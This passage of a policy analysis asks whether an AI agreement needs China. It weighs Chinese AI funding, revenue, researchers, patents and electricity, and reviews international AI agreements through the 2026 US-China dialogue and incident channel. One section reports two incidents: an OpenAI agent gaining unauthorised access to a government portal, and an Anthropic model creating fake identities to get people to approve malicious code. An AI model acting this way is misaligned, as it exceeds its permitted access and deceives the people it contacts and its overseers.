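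The effect will depend on how the ministry uses its licences. If it approves nearly everything, little will change for foreign companies, though Chinese developers will have some extra paperwork. If it keeps the strongest models in China, foreigners may have to use them through services run by Chinese companies. Those companies could monitor requests and cut off a user planning an attack, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. They could also raise prices or cut off a whole country during a political dispute. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

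Commercial and strategic motives may matter more to the ministry than safety. It might approve a popular model that is good at hacking so that foreign companies come to depend on Chinese technology, or block a harmless one for fear of losing China's lead. Other countries can't make the ministry test models for dangerous abilities before licensing them, but they could negotiate for such tests in an agreement with Beijing. If the draft becomes law, China would already have a licensing system through which to apply them.

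## Money, researchers and electricity

An AI agreement has to last for years, so whether it needs China depends partly on whether Chinese companies can stay only months behind American ones. If the Chinese companies were about to run out of money, researchers or electricity, other governments could leave China out and wait for them to fall behind.

### Private investment and state funds

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford HAI. A few huge deals explain much of the gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors that year. For the whole period from 2013 to 2025, the ratio is only 5.7 to 1.

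These figures come from Quid and leave out government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that China's government guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI firms. The AI portion is almost 15 times China's private investment in 2025, but it covers 24 years and averages $7.7 billion a year. Even if the funds had spent it all in the last ten of those years, the average would be $18.4 billion a year. Adding that amount to China's private investment would reduce the American lead from 23 times to about 9 times.

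The estimate may also be too high. It implies that a fifth of all guidance-fund money went to AI over a period that began when few Chinese companies worked on it, so its definition of an AI firm is probably broad. Quid may also already count some of the money. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that state investors have led some of the sector's largest funding rounds, and a database of private deals could include those rounds in full.

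More recent figures suggest a similar amount. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) summarises a report from the American research firm Rhodium Group. Equity investment in Chinese AI had reached 282 billion yuan (about $42 billion) by 21 August 2026, and state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment. If that share applies to the equity total, the state invested about $10.5 billion in under eight months, an annual rate of roughly $16 billion. This is very little compared with American private capital, though it is a lot by Chinese standards.

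The 2025 comparison is already out of date for the leading Chinese laboratories. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised about twenty times as much, 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), from private investors and stock-market listings. The American laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion over a period in which all Chinese AI startups together raised less than a tenth of that, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

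### Capital spending

Investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba can build a data centre with money from online shopping, just as Google can with money from advertising. Capital spending, which covers long-lasting purchases such as buildings and chips, is therefore a better measure of how much each country is building.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. The estimate is based on the plans of large internet companies and state telecoms operators, and ByteDance accounts for the largest part of the increase. The paper puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion, or 5.8 times the Chinese figure. That ratio is a quarter of the ratio for private investment.

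It is less clear whether China is catching up. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies outspent Chinese ones on data centres by about ten to one in 2025. That ratio and the 2026 ratio of about six to one probably use different definitions. China's 2026 figure implies that it spent between $65 billion and $70 billion in 2025. If American companies spent ten times that, or at least $650 billion, their spending grew by less than a quarter in 2026, which seems low for a boom this size. Late in 2025, according to Bamboo Works, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to spend 15–20% as much as their American counterparts in 2026. Rhodium's report gives the same range for the two countries.

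A yuan also buys more in China than its exchange rate suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese AI engineers earn about $57,000 a year, far below American salaries, and land and construction are cheaper too. Chips are not, especially for a company that has to buy them from smugglers. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 40% of Chinese spending goes on things that cost half as much as in the United States, and that the rest costs the same. (Both numbers are invented.) China's spending would then be worth

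$139 billion × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ $195 billion

at American prices, or 24% of American spending instead of 17%. That is a real improvement, but the United States would still be spending four times as much.

Companies in both countries are straining to pay for their AI spending. The combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital spending) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies covered the difference by taking on a net $163 billion of debt in six months. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, so a fall in the stock market would hurt them more, while a bond market crisis would do more damage in the United States. Rhodium adds that slow consumer spending in China is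 reducing the profits that internet companies could put into AI.

Beijing could provide more funding, but its freedom to do so is limited. RAND finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or declined since about 2022, as local governments ran short of money, and that the state now relies more on guidance funds and directed credit. State money also goes mainly to hardware. According to Bianews, state-backed investors supply 47% of the funding for chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14%. Rhodium expects state investment to keep favouring chips over frontier laboratories.

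A determined holdout could still pay for one very large model. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would need 325,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, these would cost about $10 billion, or 7% of China's AI capital spending in 2026, and the owner could reuse them afterwards. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about $100 billion worth of chips, nearly three-quarters of a year's spending at the 2026 rate. China could afford that over a few years if suppliers were willing to sell it the chips.

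### How Chinese AI companies earn money

Revenue matters too, because a laboratory that depends on investors' money can last only as long as they keep funding it. Epoch AI found that six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This finding is based on the annualised figures below, which Zhang reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* for September 2026. Annualised figures project a company's recent revenue over a full year.

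| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The Chinese total of $11 billion would be higher under a broader definition, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover selling access to models. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion from AI-related products in the second quarter, a rate of about $7.3 billion a year. Using that annual figure would raise the Chinese share from 10% to 15%.

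Chinese companies' consumer apps attract many users but make little profit. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, but most Chinese users pay nothing. MiniMax disclosed that its apps had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.77 million paid, and that it kept less than 5% of the apps' revenue after direct costs. About 6% of its users paid, close to ChatGPT's 5%, but Chinese companies charge less. A subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs 79 yuan, about $12, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

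Selling access to models through a programming interface should be more profitable, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compete with it to sell that access. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published its weights. A day later 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model grew by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

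Custom systems for governments and businesses pay better. In 2025 they made up 73.7% of Z.ai's sales, and the company kept almost half of the revenue from them after direct costs. But each customer needs its own installation and maintenance, so costs rise along with sales, and Z.ai let custom systems fall to 13.5% of its sales in the first half of 2026.

Moonshot is trying licence fees instead. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and have annual revenue above $20 million must negotiate a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which reportedly wants up to 30% of what American cloud companies earn from the model. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce these terms, because American copyright generally requires a human author and a model's weights come from an automated process.

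The largest companies can also earn money from AI indirectly. ByteDance's video model makes short dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, over 95% of them made with AI, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. Their producers buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, to find an audience. None of this advertising counts as AI revenue in the table.

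Low prices also hold down Chinese companies' revenue. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites Rhodium's estimate that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for between $0.04 and $0.50, compared with $2–4 for Anthropic's most expensive Claude models. Lower revenue leaves the Chinese companies less to spend on their next models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

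Investors are betting that revenue will catch up. Bianews reports that DeepSeek's valuation is 163 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Z.ai's growth helps explain this optimism, since its annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. If investors lost confidence, smaller laboratories might have to close or find a rich owner. Alibaba and ByteDance would very likely continue, and DeepSeek is already partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference.

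The Asia Society also finds that Chinese developers earn little at home except from video generation, and that foreign customers now drive their growth. This gives a coalition some leverage beyond chips. If its members stopped their companies from paying Chinese developers, those developers would lose their fastest-growing source of income. The threat would work better against Moonshot, which wants a share of American cloud revenue, than against ByteDance, which has a huge advertising business in China.

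### Researchers

The United States still has the largest pool of AI researchers outside China, but it now attracts far fewer newcomers. Stanford HAI counted 220,520 in the United States in 2025, using data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors from their papers, data and models. That was more than four times as many as in India, which came next. The number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

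Stanford HAI's chart of these movements shows net arrivals, the number of researchers who come minus the number who leave. Averaged over 12 months, this figure peaked at 325 in 2022 and was 26 in 2025. Some of the fall may therefore come from more researchers leaving, rather than fewer arriving. Both figures are tiny compared with the 220,520 already in the United States, so the decline will take years to affect the size of the American workforce. It could matter sooner if those no longer coming include many of the best researchers.

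Zeki's data leave out China, so they can't show whether researchers there who would once have moved to the United States are now staying. The most-cited papers give some indication of where leading researchers work, because Stanford HAI assigns each paper to the countries of its authors' institutions. In 2021, 64 of the top 100 had an author working in the United States and 33 had one in China. By 2024 the numbers were 46 and 41, reducing the American lead from 31 papers to 5. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and recent rankings can still change as citations accumulate.

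China produces one and a half to two times as many PhDs in fields relevant to AI as the United States does, according to Fortune. A frontier laboratory needs only a small fraction of these graduates, so a shortage of researchers is unlikely to make Chinese companies fall behind the frontier.

But their experience is mostly with foreign hardware. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examines advertisements from six leading Chinese AI companies and finds that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Engineers who know Nvidia's software have to learn new tools before they can get the most out of Huawei's chips.

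### Papers and patents

China published 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, compared with 7.3% for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. The database lists no country for another 39% of papers. If those papers have the same mix of countries as the rest, the true shares are about 29% and 12%. The count includes only papers in English, which probably lowers China's share.

China received 20.6% of citations in 2024 and the United States 12.6%, but the average American paper seems to get about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, based on each country's share of citations divided by its share of papers. Paper and citation counts reflect little of what frontier companies know. Companies contributed 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and only 6 in 2024, while their share of notable models rose to over 90%.

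China's lead in patents is much larger. It granted 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024, and the United States granted 12%. Sceptics say that subsidies and official targets encourage Chinese applicants to file patents of little value, and citation data partly support them. American patents receive 52% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, and Chinese patents receive 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones. But Chinese patents are newer on average, so inventors have had less time to cite them, and inventors everywhere prefer to cite patents from their own country.

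Chinese AI patents look better when judged by share prices. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* summarises a 2026 working paper by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who measured a patent's value by how much the company's share price rose on the day it received the patent, after allowing for wider market movements. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, including those held by Chinese state-owned companies and universities. Private Chinese firms were also slightly more likely to cite patents from these state bodies than from one another. This is good evidence that many Chinese AI patents have some value, but not that they are as valuable as American ones, because the comparison is with other Chinese patents.

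Fang and colleagues also had to decide which patents count as AI patents. The American patent office's classifier finds fewer than 40% of true AI patents, and most of the patents it flags are not about AI. They trained a language model that finds 91%, with few mistakes. Using this model, they counted 183,302 Chinese grants and 48,197 American ones in 2023, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 give a ratio of about 6 to 1.

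The two sources also disagree about who learns from whom. Stanford HAI says American patents often cite Chinese ones, while the reverse is much rarer. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors cite American patents far more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese ones. This may be because Stanford HAI counts total citations, which depend on how many patents each country has and how many references its patent office expects, while Fang and colleagues measure each side's tendency to cite the other. Their approach seems better suited to the question, and their results suggest that Chinese inventors still depend on American research.

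Patent counts are a weak measure of frontier model development. IBM and Microsoft hold the most American AI patents in nearly every subfield, but neither was among the leading developers of notable models in 2025.

### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China added roughly eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI*. Capacity is the most a power station can supply at once, and solar and wind farms reach it only some of the time, so the difference in usable electricity may be smaller. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power by 2030. By comparison, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

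The power surplus helps China because its chips are less energy-efficient. At Huawei's Horinger data centre, each H100-equivalent uses roughly an extra kilowatt, which adds up to about 9,200 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs around $740, a small amount next to the $31,000 price of an H100. A company can therefore afford the extra electricity where the supply is plentiful.

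The number of chips that a given supply of electricity can run is

H100-equivalents = power available ÷ power per H100-equivalent

so 400 gigawatts could run 190 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts each, about nine times the world's stock at the end of 2025. Huawei's entire output in 2026, some 880,000 H100-equivalents, needs less than 2 gigawatts. Spare electricity therefore makes inefficient chips cheap enough to use, but it can't make up for how few of them Chinese factories produce.

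American companies are much more likely than Chinese ones to own chips they don't have enough electricity to run. Nvidia should make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At about 1 kilowatt each, these would need some 24 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's AI data centres had in 2025. The real figure will be lower, because Nvidia's newest chips do more work per kilowatt and not all of them will go to the United States.

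The time needed to connect a new data centre to the grid matters as much as total capacity. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a batch of chips that waits a year for power will start work as a 60% smaller share of that stock than if it had been connected immediately. A country that connects data centres faster therefore gets more out of the same chips.

So far, forecasts don't show electricity constraints ending the United States' lead. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's expects American data centres of all kinds to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and Chinese ones 67. Chinese capacity would grow faster, at about 19% a year compared with 14%. But in the last year of the forecast, the United States would add about 12 gigawatts and China about 11, so the gap would keep widening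 slightly.

### Which inputs favour each country

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge who leads in each layer of the AI industry. They rate China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They rate the G7 and some partners dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital services, and call AI models a tie. The United States therefore shares most of its advantage in chips with its allies, and could lose some of it if they stopped cooperating.

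For the next two or three years, chips and access to capital favour the United States. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both countries, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. A financial crash could hurt American companies more, since they have borrowed heavily to build data centres. It would slow frontier development more than China's efforts to follow, because a follower can spend less.

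China controls most of its strengths at home, namely electricity, engineers and cheap construction, but its main weakness is in goods that other countries can refuse to sell it. That weakness should matter less as its factories improve. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes chips equal to 12–18 million H100s in 2030. Running them all would take 25–38 gigawatts at Horinger's rate, less than a tenth of the spare power Goldman Sachs expects China to have by then. China's electricity would therefore be most useful at about the time foreign chip controls were losing their effect.

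## What agreements with and without China have achieved

Since 2023 governments have announced more than a dozen international texts on AI, some with and some without China. If China's participation made a large difference, the texts it joined should have achieved something the others didn't. The table lists the main texts, and "both" means the United States and China.

| Date | Agreement and subject | Parties | Binding? | Checked? | What followed |
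|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hague call to action on military AI | About 60 countries, including both | No | No | Further summits in 2024 and 2026 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including both | No | No | More summits and an international scientific report |
| November 2023 | American-led declaration on military AI | Nearly 60 countries by late 2024, including the United States but not China | No | No | Meetings of the endorsing countries |
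| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | No | No | No agreed risk thresholds by the next summit |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States but not China | Yes, for states that ratify it | Parties report to one another | Canada and Japan signed in 2025 |
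| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | 61 countries, including the United States but not China | No | No | A third summit, in Spain |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons | The United States and China | No | No | No official talks devoted to AI until 2026 |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States | No | No | A further summit, in India |
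| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | All UN members, without a vote | No | No | A 40-member panel, which the United States voted against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña commitments on military AI | 35 of the 85 countries present, including neither | No | No | A narrower US–China understanding in November |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration on the impact of AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including both | No | No | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools |
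| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | No | No | A November exchange that neither government has publicly confirmed |
| November 2026 | Declaration on AI supply chains | The United States and nine others, not China | No | No | Plans for five working groups |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | The United States and China, by the American account | No | No | Nothing about it in the Chinese accounts |

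Both countries took part in seven of these fourteen agreements. The United States took part in five without China, China took part in one without the United States, and the remaining one involved neither. The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty, and no outside inspector checks compliance with any of the fourteen.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and persuaded both the United States and China to join its declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration did not require any company to change how it developed AI, but the summit started the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

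Chinese officials took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but didn't sign the ministerial statement. The governments that signed made a more specific promise, to work out the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, and to develop proposals before the following summit. Leaving China out may have made this promise easier to write, but the governments didn't keep it. The following summit, in Paris nine months later, produced no agreed thresholds.

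In Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, although China's government hadn't signed the summit's main statement. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did several companies from other countries. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance. The resemblance suggests that ideas from Seoul reached Chinese companies without their government's signature. It's less clear that those ideas changed much, given the safeguards missing from the documents for DeepSeek's V4.

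At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government wanted the declaration to be clearer on global governance and to cover national security more fully. We can infer little about China from this, because the American position had changed when a new president took office a few weeks earlier.

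A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China were both signatories again. The New Delhi declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns access to AI and its economic benefits, so neither government had to restrict its companies to sign it.

### The United Nations and China's own organisation

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding.

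In August 2025 the assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. When it approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could go ahead without US support because it reviews evidence and does not require American companies to stop doing anything.

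Beijing wants the UN to have the central role, but in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China offered the city as its headquarters. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may spread Chinese models and standards, but they can't bind American developers.

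### Military AI

The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the documents from the main series of summits on military AI. In The Hague in 2023, they joined about 60 countries in a modest call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint and China didn't. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of commitments that included testing, risk assessments and clear chains of command, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

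The commitments grew more detailed as the great powers left. This makes texts with and without China hard to compare. If those without China are stricter, its absence may have allowed the stricter terms, or China may have refused to sign because of them.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons allows a fairer comparison, since nuclear powers have made it both with and without China. The United States, Britain and France made it in 2022. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so publicly. China's agreement extended the promise to the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, which an agreement without China could not have done. The promise may not have changed any government's behaviour. Nobody inspects the software in nuclear command systems, and there is little sign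 that any of the four governments had planned to let software make the decision.

### What groups without China have done

The Council of Europe's convention shows that countries can agree on binding rules without China, but it requires little of the companies that build frontier models. It mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures. The convention exempts national security activities.

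Some of the most useful work has come from government testers, who don't need a treaty to do it. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes without China. The network's members have since run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same models. The joint British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't need Beijing's participation either, but the institutes had no power to make the company change the model.

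A coalition without China needn't prevent talks with China either. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new declaration on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. China News Service and Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, report that ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common property of humanity and objected to ideological lines and exclusive small circles. She added only that the two sides were in contact about the meeting. The meeting went ahead, and so did the American plan to tighten chip controls, which Washington announced that same day.

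### From Geneva to Washington

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

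Trump and Xi revived the idea of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of such channels. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives one reason for doubt, which is that leaders' backing "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on each side can evaluate models, define thresholds and approve follow-up work.

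The talks took another four months to begin. Chen (2026) described them in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. In practice, they took place on the same weekend as trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed both subjects with China's vice-premier He Lifeng just before the September summit, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI exchanges as part of the economic and trade consultations.

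Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. But Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the new stability more durable.

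Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

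*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts two cases that show why the definition matters. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Neither incident obviously threatened China's national security, so under a narrow definition the United States might have had no reason to warn China. A broad definition would have required it to tell its main rival about its leading companies' failures. American officials may dislike the broad definition for that reason, but under the narrow one, many accidents that other developers could learn from could go unreported in the channel.

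The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, as writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". One of Beijing's aims is a larger role for the UN. The two governments can put off this disagreement while they only exchange views, but it would return as soon as they wanted other countries to join.

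### Shenzhen, and what comes next in Miami

The dialogue's next exchange was due in November. On 8 October, a reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

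Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese accounts of the meeting mention no session of the dialogue, and there was no public confirmation of one by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' discussion as the November exchange. Either way, there is no public evidence that the two governments have shared testing methods.

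The Chinese accounts do not include the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a broader appeal from Xi to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account has much the same wording.

The table compares the two sides' versions of the September and November agreements.

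| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI", except where Xinhua's Chinese account paraphrases Trump |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |
| Human control, September | Not part of the agreed passage on AI | Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control |
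| Human control, November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | AI must always stay under human control |

Most of these differences are small. The two governments could run an incident channel even if they called the technology by different names. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the September talks as the first.

The difference over military decisions matters more. Bessent's account may well be accurate, since governments often leave things out of their summaries and Xi's words are broad enough to cover military uses as well as civilian ones such as customer-service software. After the Lima meeting in 2024, both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons, so each could quote the other, but after Shenzhen the US government could quote only its own treasury secretary. If China's army later let software start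 an operation without human approval, the Chinese government could deny having promised anything specific.

Bessent described the understanding as separate from the race. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

In Shenzhen, the United States and China agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, which could include AI. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Presidents Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. A wider agreement on AI looks unlikely there, because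 the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

### Why the two governments started talking

China's capacity is an obvious explanation for the talks, and Chinese officials offer it themselves. In May, Guo called the two countries the "two leading AI powers". In September, Xi told Trump that both countries had strong AI capabilities and should draw on each other's strengths, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

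Some Chinese commentators go further, Asia Times reports, and say Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed its 28 partnerships in July. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the partnerships can't have started the process.

Capacity is also a poor explanation for the timing of the talks. China was already the second AI power in 2025, when DeepSeek's models alarmed American politicians, yet the two governments held no official talks devoted to AI that year. Trump was escalating a trade war with China at the time. AI returned to the agenda after trade relations improved, and the September summit that set up the AI dialogue also extended the trade truce by two months.

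The choice of negotiators also suggests a focus on trade. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported that the two countries' trade teams now do most of the coordination on AI, whereas the first round was handled as science and technology diplomacy. The trade teams meet often, so adding AI to their agenda was easy. Fudan therefore expects the dialogue to lean towards trade-related issues, including export controls. Disputes over soybeans or rare earths could then disrupt it.

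Recent accidents may explain why the governments added an incident channel. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases became public too late to influence the May agreement, but before September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, also resigned publicly before September. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation. Trump at first dismissed fears of existential risk as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, but weeks later he agreed to the channel.

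Trade therefore seems to explain the timing better than capacity does, and the accidents may explain what the presidents added in September. Capacity still helps explain why they discussed AI at all, since most countries that negotiate tariffs with the United States have no companies whose models could cause an incident Washington would need to hear about at once. The 2026 talks are reasonable evidence that China's capacity makes it worth talking to, but weak evidence that capacity forces either government to accept limits, since neither has accepted any.

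### What China's participation changed

A fair test would compare two similar texts, one with China and one without, and measure what companies or armies did afterwards. There are almost no such comparisons in the record. Two of the joint texts and the Shenzhen understanding are bilateral, so they included China by design. That leaves four wider texts with both countries and five that the United States joined without China. Only one of these nine is a treaty, and it is among the five without China. This is far too little evidence for a general rule.

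The American change of government also complicates the comparison, because the texts since then, taken alone, could make the United States look like the harder country to bring into an agreement. The United States joined all the wider texts in the table that came out while Biden was president. Since January 2025 it has refused the Paris statement and the A Coruña commitments and voted against the UN panel's members. But it signed in New Delhi and leads the supply-chain declaration, so it objects only to some kinds of text.

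Every AI agreement China has joined is voluntary and has no compliance checks, so China's signature alone does not make an agreement strong. Other countries have made binding rules and tested Chinese models without China's participation. Neither their rules nor the agreements China joined have bound a Chinese developer in China. No binding limit on frontier training has ever existed, with or without China, so nobody has seen whether a holdout would defeat one.

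The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence, because some of its failures should become visible. Suppose that journalists, researchers or victims reveal serious incidents that the two governments should have reported to each other. Then a rough measure of how well the channel works is

share reported = revealed incidents with an earlier warning ÷ all revealed incidents that required one

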